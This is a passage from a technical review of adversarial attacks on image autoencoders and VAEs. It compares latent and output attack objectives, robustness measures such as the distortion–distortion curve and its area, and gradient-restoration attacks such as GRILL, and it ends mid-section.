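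An attack can also target the variance of the code instead of its mean. *Location Matters* (2026) aims to stop people from training image generators to imitate a particular person's face. It maximises the total variance of the code for a protected photograph to make codes sampled from the distribution less informative. Increasing the variance alone does not affect a system that uses only the mean code, so a tester should check whether the system uses the mean or a sample before choosing this objective.

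### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

Kos and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs and VAE-GANs, but report results mainly for the VAE-GANs because their reconstructions were better. A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real images from the decoder's output. Feedback from the discriminator replaces pixel-by-pixel error when training the decoder. The codes had 50 numbers for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the researchers reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They decoded the mean code except when testing the effect of sampling.

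On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled the classifier almost every time but often failed to change the reconstruction as intended. When the target was a 4, none of the altered digits was reconstructed as a 4, according to the researchers' automatic measure, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues suggest that the classifier confidently mislabels codes far from any it saw in training, which the decoder can't turn into plausible digits. Label attacks had a similar weakness against face verification.

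The latent attack did much better. Almost every altered digit aimed at 0 was reconstructed as a 0, with a smaller average change to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its L2 norm of 2.96 over 784 pixels still corresponds to a typical change of about 27 steps out of 255, well above Sabour and colleagues' usual limit of 10 for photographs. Random noise of the same size as the one-step attack's changes did not noticeably alter the reconstructions.

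The choice of target image also affected the result. In one set of trials, Kos and colleagues used the code of a single random image from each class as the target, and the model reconstructed none of the digits aimed at the chosen 8 as an 8. When they instead used the average code of all the 8s in the training set, it reconstructed between 12% and 100% of the altered digits as an 8, depending on the original digit. The average was not better for every class, and the researchers judged the two methods similarly effective overall. Still, a failed attack on one target image may reflect a poor target more than a robust model. Averaging also lets an attacker choose a style, for example by averaging only 7s with thin strokes.

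On SVHN, the researchers judged by eye that about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. They found no effective setting for the classifier attack.

In the first 12 examples of the latent attack, which used one particular 0 as the target, the autoencoder reconstructed 11 images as zeros. But four of the altered inputs would not deceive a careful sender. Two already looked like zeros, and two more looked like either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas.

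The comparison may also have put the output attack at a disadvantage. Kos and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ for both attacks on SVHN, but the two losses have different scales, so the same $\lambda$ can limit one attack more than the other. The output attack did make smaller changes, with an average norm of 2.36 against 2.80. That difference seems too small by itself to explain 85 successes against 5, but a lower $\lambda$ might have let the output attack succeed more often.

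On CelebA, the order reversed and the output attack did better. The latent attack, with $\lambda = 0.5$, made most reconstructions resemble the target face, with an average change of 9.78. The output attack, with $\lambda = 0.75$, gave what Kos and colleagues call even better results, with a smaller average change of 8.98. They tried a range of values of $\lambda$ for both attacks on this dataset. Their summary that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results" therefore doesn't fit their results on faces.

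### Why attacks on the output sometimes fail

Tabacof and colleagues also tried attacking the output directly, but reported that this only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues noted that their own results differed and that the earlier paper doesn't explain its exact settings. Two years later, Gondim-Ribeiro worked with two of the original researchers, Tabacof and Valle, on a third set of experiments, in which output attacks worked. The table compares the three studies.

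| | Tabacof and colleagues | Kos and colleagues | Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | VAE | Mainly VAE-GAN | VAE and DRAW |
| Size of code | 20 or 100 | 50, 1,024 or 2,048 | 32, 128, 256 or 2,048 |
| Output attack aims at | The target | The target's reconstruction | The target image |
| Optimiser for the attack | Not stated | Adam | L-BFGS-B |
| Code given to the decoder | Random samples | The mean | Random samples |
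| Result of the output attack | Blurring only | Success on MNIST and CelebA, mostly failure on SVHN | Results similar to or better than the latent attack's, except on MNIST |

Any of the differences between the first two columns could explain why Kos and colleagues succeeded where Tabacof and colleagues failed. A target's reconstruction is easier to match than the target itself, because the decoder can already produce it. Decoding the mean removes the random noise from an output loss, though the KL loss in Tabacof and colleagues' latent attack never had that noise. A VAE-GAN's decoder also tends to produce sharper images.

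The 2018 experiments make these explanations less convincing. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used ordinary VAEs, aimed at the target image itself and drew random codes, as in 2016, but their output attacks still worked. Their codes for MNIST and SVHN were also similar in size to those of 2016. The most likely remaining cause is the optimiser and its settings, but the 2016 paper gives too little detail to confirm this.

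The optimiser plausibly matters so much because a search on the output loss can end at a blurry image. Suppose the source digit is a white stroke covering 50 pixels and the target is a white stroke covering 50 different pixels. The squared distance between them is 100, but it is only 50 between a blank image and the target, and 25 between the target and an image with both strokes in mid-grey. The output loss therefore falls as the reconstruction turns into a grey mixture, and a search that stops early or gets stuck there will return a blur. Blurring doesn't lower a latent loss in this way, because a latent loss doesn't compare pixels.

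Kos and colleagues report that output and latent attacks gave identical results on MNIST when both imitated the same images, and they say this is to be expected. But the success rates match exactly for every pair of source and target digits, which is very unlikely for searches that minimise different losses. The rates from their other runs of the output attack differ, so a copying error may be responsible.

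Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two attacks more systematically, at 51 settings of $C$ for each of 20 image pairs per dataset. Their score summarises how closely the reconstruction approaches the target for a given distortion of the input. Scores run from about 0 to 100, and lower scores mean a more effective attack. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds an image over several steps, here 16, using attention to focus on part of the image at each step.

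| Model | Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | Latent | 27 | 19 | 31 |
| VAE, fully connected | Output | 35 | 19 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | Latent | 35 | 18 | 28 |
| VAE, convolutional | Output | 56 | 19 | 24 |
| DRAW | Latent | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| DRAW | Output | 69 | 34 | 40 |

On the two simpler models, the latent attack was better on MNIST, the attacks were about equal on SVHN, and the output attack was slightly better on CelebA. The CelebA result agrees with Kos and colleagues' result. The near-equality on SVHN contrasts with their 85 against 5, which makes it more likely that using a single value of $\lambda$ weakened their output attack, though differences between the models could also have contributed. Even the successful attacks of 2018 visibly distorted the input whenever they reproduced the target well, so "success" here means only that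 the output attack was competitive with the latent attack.

Testing a model with only one attack objective can be misleading. The latent attack barely affected DRAW, while the output attack reached scores on SVHN and CelebA fairly close to those of the simpler models. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possibility is that a latent attack on DRAW must match codes from all 16 steps, including details that hardly affect the final picture, while an output attack can use any sequence of codes that produces the target image. The attack on the fine-tuned CaffeNet likewise made little progress on FC7 but succeeded on the class scores.

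The latent attack has an advantage of its own, which is that two images with exactly the same distribution of codes are interchangeable for every system that reads the codes, including the decoder. Willetts and colleagues consider robustness to latent attacks particularly important when another system uses the encoder's output. If only the reconstruction matters, as in the compression scenario, the output attack measures the harm more directly. In their version of it, the altered image's codes should give a high probability to the target image itself:

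$$\min_d \; -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x_s+d)}\big[\log p(x_t|z)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(z|x_s+d)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda\lVert d\rVert_2.$$

The expectation is over random codes, so this loss accounts for the encoder's uncertainty. Kos and colleagues checked separately whether random codes would undo an attack computed for the mean code. On most examples, sampling changed the reconstruction only slightly and the attack still worked. A model with wider distributions might give a different result, so if a compressor samples its codes, a tester should repeat the final check with random draws.

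Neither objective is reliably stronger, so a tester with enough computing time should run both, or add one of the later objectives that combine latent and output distance.

### Attacks without a target

A tester who only wants to know how badly a reconstruction can go wrong may drop the target and maximise the distance from the source's own code. Kos and colleagues tried this by reversing the latent loss:

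$$\min_d \; \lambda\lVert d\rVert_2 - \lVert E(x_s + d) - E(x_s)\rVert_2.$$

They report that maximizing the distance from the source's code normally failed to produce a reasonable adversarial image, because that distance can keep growing and so the loss has no lower bound. In a targeted attack, the distance to the target's code can't fall below zero, and once the codes match, any further change to the image only adds to the penalty.

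Suppose the encoder is linear and, in its most sensitive direction, each unit of change to the image moves the code by 5 units. The objective along that direction is then $(\lambda - 5)\lVert d\rVert_2$. If $\lambda$ is below 5, every further change lowers the objective, so the search continues indefinitely. If $\lambda$ is above 5, the best choice is to change nothing. No value of $\lambda$ makes a moderate change the best solution. A real encoder isn't linear, and the limits on pixel values would eventually stop the search, but possibly only after it had made the source image unrecognisable.

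A fixed perturbation budget solves this problem. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) formulates the untargeted latent attack as

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \Delta\big(E(x_{\text{adv}}),\, E(x_s)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x_s\rVert_p \le c,$$

where $\Delta$ is a distance, $p$ selects the norm and $c$ is the budget. Projected gradient descent keeps the image within the budget. The distance then has a maximum, because the encoder is continuous and the set of permitted images is limited. The untargeted output attack has the same form, with reconstructions in place of codes.

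The search should start from a small random change to the image. At the unaltered image the distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero and gives the optimiser no direction to move in.

An output distance often has a ceiling even without a budget. If the decoder keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, two reconstructed MNIST digits can't be more than 28 apart in L2 distance, because $\sqrt{784} = 28$. This ceiling doesn't limit how much the attack changes the source image, so the tester still needs a budget. Two attacks with equal budgets may also differ in how easy they are to notice. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) found that an untargeted output objective was stronger than a latent one on the autoencoders of recent image generators,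 but its changes were easier to see.

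## Measuring whether an attack on an autoencoder worked

In an attack on an autoencoder, the size of the change to the input and the reconstruction's distance from the target both vary gradually, so success can't be measured by counting flipped labels. Kos and colleagues note that an attacker who needs only one good result can look through the candidates and choose the best. But comparing models or attacks over thousands of images requires an automatic measure.

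### Classifying the reconstruction

Kos and colleagues judge each attack with $h$, the small classifier of latent codes from their classifier attack. Applying $h$ to the code of the altered image would reveal little about the picture, because the attack has just manipulated that code. They instead encode the reconstruction as if it were a new image and classify the result:

$$\hat{y} = h\big(E(D(E(x_{\text{adv}})))\big).$$

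The reconstruction comes from the decoder, so it probably lacks the pixel changes that misled the encoder the first time. Kos and colleagues report that passing the reconstruction through the encoder again improved the classifier's accuracy on altered images by 60% on average.

They compute two success rates from these labels. The untargeted rate is the share of images for which $\hat{y}$ differs from the true label, and the targeted rate is the share for which $\hat{y}$ is the attacker's target label. Both exclude source images that already belong to the target class, so the targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted one. When the latent attack aimed handwritten 2s at the average code of the 5s, the untargeted rate was 98%, but the targeted rate was only 71%.

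The extra pass makes the largest difference for the classifier attack. When the target was the digit 4, $h$ labelled every altered image a 4 when applied directly to the code, but none after the extra pass. The result after the extra pass matches the pictures.

In other cases the rates don't match how the reconstructions look. Kos and colleagues write that the same attack on handwritten 5s produced reconstructions that look like a 0 or a 3, but the classifier still classified about 97% of them as 5s after the extra pass. For latent attacks on house numbers, they found 85 in 100 convincing by eye, but the targeted rate for zeros was only 48% to 71%, depending on the source digit.

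The classifier's ordinary mistakes can also inflate the untargeted rate. On house numbers, the output attack rarely produced the target digit, but it appeared to change the class of 33% to 43% of the 8s and 8% to 19% of the 1s. These figures depended much more on the source digit than on the target, which would happen if the classifier misread many reconstructed 8s even without an attack. A tester can check this by putting unaltered images through the same extra pass and reporting their error rate alongside the attack's.

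Even a perfect classifier would measure only the class of the reconstruction. In the example of a kitten that turns into a payment request, a classifier trained to recognise payment requests might count a reconstruction with an illegible account number as a success. The method also needs labelled data. Kos and colleagues relied on inspection for their photographs of faces, which have no natural classes.

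Work on a different kind of attack, which tries to recover a model's training data, raises a similar objection. *SoK* (2025) shows reconstructions that look like random noise but that a classifier still labels with high confidence, and concludes that classifying reconstructions is an ineffective test of their quality. In experiments on the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) judges some attacks by the CLIP similarity between a generated image and its prompt. This works for images without classes, but like classification, it measures whether the subject is right, not whether a particular picture has appeared.

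### Plotting the change to the input against the result

Tabacof and colleagues show the whole range of trade-offs the attack can reach instead of choosing a criterion for success. For each pair of source and target images, they run the attack at 100 values of the penalty $C$, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$, and plot each result as a point. The horizontal axis shows how much the attack changed the input, and the vertical axis shows how far the reconstruction remains from the target. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues later named this a distortion–distortion plot.

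Raw distances would make pairs hard to compare, so both axes are normalised. Write $R(x)$ for the model's reconstruction of an image $x$. The coordinates are

$$u = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x_s\rVert_2}{\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert_2}, \qquad v = \frac{\lVert R(x_{\text{adv}}) - x_t\rVert_2 - \lVert R(x_t) - x_t\rVert_2}{\lVert R(x_s) - x_t\rVert_2 - \lVert R(x_t) - x_t\rVert_2}.$$

At $u = 0$ the input is unchanged, and at $u = 1$ the change is as large as replacing the source with the target would require. At $v = 1$ the reconstruction is as far from the target as the ordinary reconstruction of the source is. At $v = 0$ it is as close to the target as the model's reconstruction of the target itself, which is the best an attacker can reasonably expect.

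Suppose the source and target are 10 units apart and the attack moves the source by 3, so $u = 0.3$. The model's reconstruction lies 9 units from the target when the input is the source, 2 units when it is the target, and 4 units when it is the attacked source, so $v = (4-2)/(9-2) = 0.29$. Because a VAE's reconstructions vary with the random draw, Tabacof and colleagues average each point over 100 draws.

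They plotted 25 pairs for each combination of dataset (MNIST or SVHN) and model (a VAE or a plain autoencoder). In all four plots, the lines at first fell almost straight, so each improvement in the reconstruction required a proportional increase in the change to the input. The lines then levelled off at a point they call the hinge, where the altered image's code essentially matched the target's and a larger change did not improve the reconstruction further.

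A hinge further to the right means a more resistant model, because the attacker has to change the image more to succeed. By this measure, VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders, and MNIST models were much more resistant than SVHN models. Tabacof and colleagues compared the plots by eye, so the small difference between the two kinds of autoencoder is weak evidence that VAEs are more resistant. Architecture is unlikely to fully explain the larger difference between datasets. Their MNIST network was fully connected with 20 latent numbers and their SVHN network was convolutional with 100, but Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also found SVHN easier to attack when they used the same fully connected design on both datasets.

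### Why a classifier's answer seems to jump

Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a sudden drop, where a little more distortion would transform the reconstruction. Classifiers do seem to behave that way. When the researchers attacked classifiers on the same datasets with a similar range of penalties, the probability of the wrong class rose abruptly at a certain distortion.

The jump became a nearly straight line when they plotted logits instead. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the score that the logistic curve converts into that probability. Suppose that each unit of change to the input adds 3 to the logit of the wrong class:

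| Change to the input | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% |

The logit rises steadily, but the two middle steps account for about 90 percentage points of the rise in probability. Tabacof and colleagues conclude that autoencoders and classifiers show the same proportional trade-off internally, and that the conversion to probabilities hides it in classifiers and helps the attacker.

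Converting logits to probabilities explains the shape of the classifier's curve, but it changes only the vertical scale, so the label flips at the same distortion on either plot. A tester could also produce a sudden jump for an autoencoder by running its reconstructions through a digit classifier, because the label would change at a definite point as a 3 gradually became an 8. The sharpness of the change therefore depends on the measure and can't show which network is more robust.

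As separate evidence for their claim that autoencoders are much more robust, Tabacof and colleagues report that distortions comparable to those that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. But the two attacks had different goals. Changing a label requires raising one score above the others, while a targeted attack on an autoencoder has to make it output a whole target image. Kos and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of the goal from that of the network, because their classifier and decoder take codes from the same encoder. The mixed results of their classifier attack show that even with a single encoder, a wrong label is easier to obtain than a chosen reconstruction.

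The evidence supports the claim that an attacker has to change a small image more to control its reconstruction than to control its label, but it doesn't establish that an autoencoder's encoder is less sensitive than a classifier's layers. A fairer test would run the same feature attack on both networks, with the same images and perturbation limit, and compare the ratios of remaining to original distance. Tabacof and colleagues' plots can't replace this test, because their horizontal axis for classifiers isn't normalised and has its zero at the point where the label flips.

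The result may also depend on the images. Sabour and colleagues needed larger budgets for some handwritten digits than for photographs. Tabacof and colleagues worked only with digits and small pictures of house numbers, and left larger images for future work.

### The area under the curve

Sets of 25 plotted lines are hard to compare, so Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reduce each line to the area under it, which they call the AUDDC (area under the distortion–distortion curve). They calculate it by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and adding up the areas of the strips below them. A higher score means a more resistant model, because the reconstruction stays further from the target as the distortion grows. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a review, lists both the AUDDC and success rates among the measures used for autoencoders.

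Take a curve through the normalised points (0, 1), (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0) and (1, 0). The area of each strip is its width multiplied by its average height:

$$0.2 \times \frac{1 + 0.5}{2} + 0.2 \times \frac{0.5 + 0}{2} + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.15 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.20.$$

A straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) has an area of 0.50, so that model is more resistant.

The score can be calculated from Tabacof and colleagues' hinge if the curve falls in a straight line to zero at $u = h$ and stays there. The area is then $h/2$, so the hinge at 0.4 in the first example gives a score of 0.20. A simple VAE scored 0.25 on average under the latent attack of Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues. If its curves had this shape, the hinge would be at about 0.5, so the attacker would have to change the input by half the distance between the two images. That fits the visible distortion in their successful attacks.

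A single area can hide differences in the part of the curve that matters most. A curve through (0, 1), (0.1, 0.3) and (1, 0) also has an area of 0.20 ($0.1 \times 0.65 + 0.9 \times 0.15$). At $u = 0.1$, this attack has covered 70% of the distance to the target, while the one in the earlier example has covered 25%. An attacker who must keep the change hard to see would therefore do much better against the second model, although both models have the same area. For this reason, $v$ at one or two small values of $u$ is worth reporting alongside the area.

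A perfect autoencoder, which copies every input exactly, also gives a reference point for the score. An attacker cannot use it to deceive a receiver, because the receiver always gets the picture that the sender saw. The attacker can still make the output resemble the target by blending the target into the source. A blend with a fraction $a$ of the target has $u = a$ and $v = 1 - a$, so the blends trace the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). By the triangle inequality, no other change of the same size brings the copy closer to the target. The perfect autoencoder therefore scores exactly 0.50, rather than 1, against the best possible output attack.

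A nearly linear trade-off is not by itself a sign of weakness, because a model that copies its input perfectly has one too. Scores well below 0.50 show that the attacker can move the reconstruction further than the input. Scores well above 0.50 can occur if the model does not reproduce traces of the target, or reconstructs blends as something unlike either image, but they can also come from a failed search. Adding simple blends of the source and target to the plot can help a tester tell these cases apart. If the blends reach points below the attack's curve, the attack did not find the best changes available.

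The normalisation also causes a problem for models that reconstruct badly. If a model returned nearly the same blur for every image, the two distances in the denominator of $v$ would be almost equal, and small errors could produce very large or even negative values. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tuned each model until it reconstructed unaltered images well, and a tester should do the same before computing the score.

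They report that the AUDDC matched their own impression of resistance better than alternatives such as the slope of a line fitted to the plot. This evidence is reasonable but limited, because they give no ratings by independent viewers.

### Replacing pixel distance

Both axes use L2 distance, which can misleadingly suggest partial success. An output attack can get stuck at a grey mixture of two strokes, which is halfway to the target by L2 distance but shows neither digit clearly. A point halfway down the curve might therefore represent either a recognisable target with small errors or such a mixture.

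Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, adapt the area to use SSIM and LPIPS, which they expect to reflect image quality better. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS compares the activations they produce in a trained classifier. Lu and Chen change the latent code directly, so their horizontal axis shows the change to the code instead of the change to an image.

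These measures don't have the natural limits that Tabacof and colleagues used, so Lu and Chen set the boundary of each area by hand. They used 0.15 for LPIPS and 0.4 for SSIM in most experiments, and 0.06 and 0.75 in one experiment. Moving the boundary changes the area, so scores are comparable only if the boundary is the same. Even then they may not be comparable, since two of Lu and Chen's VAEs scored 0.069 and 0.129 on MNIST in one comparison but both scored 0.043 in another with the same stated attack and boundary.

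Lu and Chen conclude that deterministic autoencoders are more robust than VAEs, whereas Tabacof and colleagues found VAEs slightly more robust. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an attack that starts from the code bypasses the encoder and tests only the decoder. The differences were also small. On CelebA, one pair of models had LPIPS scores of 0.0375 for the VAE and 0.0376 for its deterministic counterpart.

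### How DRAW builds an image

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used the AUDDC to test whether DRAW (Deep Recurrent Attentive Writer), which builds up its reconstruction on a canvas, resists attack better than simpler autoencoders. Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, set out the calculation. At each step, the model does the following:

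1. Subtract the current canvas from the input to get an error image, which shows what the reconstruction still lacks.
2. Read from the input and the error image, guided by the decoder's state from the previous step.
3. Update the encoder's state and use it to define a normal distribution of codes.
4. Draw a code from that distribution and use it to update the decoder's state.
5. Add the decoder's contribution to the canvas.

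The encoder and decoder are recurrent networks, so each carries a memory from one step to the next. After the last step, the canvas gives the reconstruction. The latent code consists of the codes from all the steps.

Attention restricts reading and writing to a small window, which the model can move and resize at each step. In these experiments, the window for MNIST had 8 by 8 points, and the images had 28 by 28 pixels. Without attention, the model reads and writes the whole image at every step.

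Tabacof and colleagues suggested in 2016 that DRAW might be more robust because it uses the reconstruction error to correct itself. The model compares the canvas with the input at each step, so an attack might have to mislead it repeatedly.

### What made DRAW resistant

The experiment crossed three datasets, two code sizes, two attack objectives and six versions of the models, giving 72 treatments. All treatments for a dataset used the same 20 image pairs, and each plotted point was the average of 128 attempts. The table shows the mean AUDDC over the three datasets, multiplied by 100.

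| Model | Steps | Attention | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | – | – | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | – | – | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW | 1 | No | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW | 1 | Yes | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW | 16 | No | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW | 16 | Yes | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both recurrence and attention contribute to DRAW's resistance. The results for latent attacks clearly support this. Without attention, increasing the number of steps from 1 to 16 raised the score from 19 to 75, and adding attention raised it to 95.

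The output attacks support only part of the conclusion. Attention helped with either 1 or 16 steps, but 16 steps helped only when combined with attention. Without it, 16 steps scored 26, no better than 1 step or the simple VAE. An attacker can choose the objective, so a model's resistance is at most the lower of its two scores. That score is 47 for DRAW with 16 steps and attention and 25 for the simple VAE, which is a considerable advantage but much smaller than the one in the latent scores.

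All the averages in the table have 95% confidence intervals of at most ±3 points, so chance differences between image pairs can't explain the large gaps. The intervals don't measure how much the scores would vary if the researchers retrained the model.

Their comparison of datasets fits the scores less well. They describe SVHN as the easiest dataset to attack and CelebA as the hardest. Across all models and attacks, the averages were 31 for SVHN, 40 for CelebA and 47 for MNIST, so MNIST was the hardest. CelebA scored higher than MNIST only under latent attacks, by 49 to 47, which is within the margin of error.

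Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also suspect that autoencoders that reconstruct images better are harder to attack. A possible reason is that the perfect copier scores 50 against the best output attack, about twice as much as the simple VAE, so we could expect a model that copies its input more faithfully to score closer to 50.

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST and CelebA with models of the same design, as part of their work on a defence. The column labels in their table of scores contradict their text and appear to be swapped, so it is uncertain which scores belong to the ordinary models and which to the defended ones. Three results hold whichever way one reads the columns:

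- DRAW with 16 steps and no attention scored lower than the VAE against output attacks on both datasets, which confirms that recurrence alone gives no protection against them.
- With attention, DRAW scored higher than the VAE against output attacks on MNIST.
- On CelebA, DRAW with attention scored slightly lower than the VAE against output attacks, at 0.23 against 0.24 or 0.31 against 0.37.

The CelebA result conflicts with Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' finding of 40 for DRAW and 27 for the simple VAE, so it is uncertain whether DRAW has an advantage over a simple VAE on photographs of faces.

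The latent score of 95 needs particular caution, because it is far above the 50 that a model that copied its input perfectly would get against the best output attack. If DRAW reconstructed blends of two images even roughly as blends, mixing the target into the source would have produced a much lower score than this optimised attack did. The search may have failed to find effective changes, for example because useful gradients were lost in backpropagation through 16 steps.

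## Telling a robust autoencoder from a weak attack

An attack shows only how much damage one particular search did. DRAW, for example, scored very differently under latent and output attacks. A good robustness score may mean that no harmful change exists within the budget, or that the optimiser failed to find one.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for classifiers accepted at the same machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that gave an attack little useful information. The researchers designed attacks around this problem and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the limits set in the original papers. Autoencoders can also have gradients that mislead an optimiser in these ways.

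### Rounded codes and random codes

A compression model may round its codes before storing them. A rounding function is a staircase with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero even when a slightly larger change would alter the stored code. One sign of this problem is that the attack barely changes the image. Athalye and colleagues address it by keeping the real operation when computing the model's output but replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1. The gradient is then slightly wrong, so the search may need more steps.

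Random codes cause a different problem, because a single code can give the attack the wrong direction. Suppose that raising one pixel increases the expected damage at a rate of 0.1, but the rate measured on a single random code is normally distributed around this value with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then gives the correct direction only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises this to 84%, and averaging 1,000 raises it to 99.9%.

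Athalye and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging for any model that behaves randomly. If using more draws per step increases the damage, noise was holding the attack back. A search with many small steps also averages out some of the noise, even without extra draws.

### Layers that shrink the gradient

Gradients can also fade as they pass back through a network. Multiplying a vector by a matrix stretches it by different factors in different directions. These factors are the matrix's singular values. A matrix is ill-conditioned if its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is very large.

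A layer that multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.001 has a condition number of 10,000. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors, so a gradient of (1, 1) at the layer's output becomes (10, 0.001) at its input, and (100, 0.000001) after another such layer. An optimiser that follows this gradient will hardly move in the second direction.

Every encoder that compresses its input has some insensitive directions. In *GRILL*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that trained autoencoders often have many more, and that attacks therefore stop at weak solutions. They also suggest that an encoder's insensitive directions can hide directions in which the decoder is very sensitive.

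A small gradient doesn't prove that this has happened. The factor of 0.001 applies in the forward pass too, so a small change along that direction has little effect on the layer's output. The gradient misleads the search only if a larger change, still within the budget, would take the image to a region where the network responds more strongly. The units that output zero in CaffeNet are an extreme case. A robust model and a model with misleading gradients can therefore look the same at the starting image, and telling them apart requires finding a search that does more damage within the same budget.

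### Multiplying the latent and output distances

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues start from an objective that combines the untargeted latent and output attacks. Write $\Delta_z$ for the distance between the codes of the altered and original images, and $\Delta_y$ for the distance between their reconstructions. The attack maximises the product $L = \Delta_z\,\Delta_y$. By the product rule, its gradient is

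$$\nabla L = \Delta_z\,\nabla \Delta_y + \Delta_y\,\nabla \Delta_z.$$

Suppose that the latent distance is 2 and the output distance 0.5, and that for one pixel the output gradient is 0.0001 and the latent gradient is 1. An output attack would have only the 0.0001 to work with. The combined gradient is

$$2 \times 0.0001 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5002.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the latent term, so this step is almost the same as a step of a latent attack. The output term regains influence if its gradient grows again later.

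Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues write that a significant gradient remains unless both gradients vanish together. This fails when the output distance is itself close to zero. If it is 0.0001 and the other values stay the same, the combined gradient is

$$2 \times 0.0001 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 0.0003.$$

The latent gradient is still 1, but it almost disappears in the product. This can happen at the start of a search, when the altered image is still close to the original. It can also persist on a model whose output hardly changes, which is where a reliable test matters most.

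The small gradient may not stop the search, because the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each pixel's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Maximising the logarithm of the product would also help, because the gradient in the second example would then be $1/2 + 0.0001/0.0001 = 1.5$. But neither remedy restores the latent term's share of the gradient, which falls from 99.96% in the first example to a third in the second. The search therefore still depends mostly on the weak output gradient, so a tester should run a plain latent attack as well.

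### Adding the other layers

The product helps if the latent gradient is healthy, but an ill-conditioned layer inside the encoder can weaken that gradient too. GRILL, which stands for Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers, therefore measures the distance after every layer. For a network with $n$ layers, let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the two images' activations after layer $k$, and $\delta^*$ the distance between their reconstructions. The attack maximises

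$$\delta^* \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k,$$

and the gradient is

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k\Big)\nabla \delta^* + \delta^* \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \nabla \delta_k.$$

If the third of ten layers is ill-conditioned, the gradients of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ still reach the image because they don't pass through that layer. The search can therefore keep changing the image, though a large change in the early layers won't necessarily reach the output. Because $\delta^*$ multiplies the whole sum, GRILL has the same weakness as the two-part product when the output distance is close to zero.

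### Results on five autoencoders

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five models. The β-VAE, TC-VAE, NVAE and DiffAE are autoencoders of faces, while MAE uses ImageNet photographs. TC-VAE is a relative of the β-VAE that penalises statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code. NVAE arranges its codes in a hierarchy, and DiffAE decodes with a diffusion model, which forms an image by gradually removing noise. MAE is a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of an image.

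The main experiments used universal attacks, in which a single change has to work on every image. The researchers compared GRILL with latent and output attacks, using L2, Wasserstein and cosine distances for each. They measured the L2 distortion of the output on 2,000 images per configuration. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the strongest other attack. The last column covers models with a defence that resamples the latent code before decoding.

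| Model | Ill-conditioning | L-infinity budget | Gain, no defence | Gain, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Severe in many layers | 0.025–0.05 | 38–57% | Up to 102% |
| DiffAE | Severe in the encoder's last layer | 0.21–0.30 | 14–16% | Up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| β-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | About none | Up to 78% |
| MAE | Mild | 0.05–0.09 | About none | None |

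Among the undefended models, the gain was largest on the one with the most ill-conditioned layers, as the explanation predicts. The TC-VAE result fits the explanation less well, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues take this as a sign that GRILL has benefits beyond repairing gradients. Five models are too few to separate the effect of ill-conditioning from the effects of the models' many other differences.

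The gains on NVAE and DiffAE should also be treated with caution because the comparison left out output attacks on these two models, where ill-conditioning was most severe. Decoding takes a lot of compute in these models, so the researchers ran only latent attacks and GRILL, both of which used the encoder alone. On TC-VAE, an output attack was the strongest alternative to GRILL, so a full output attack on NVAE might have narrowed the gap.

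Several further measurements bear on whether GRILL works for the reason its designers give:

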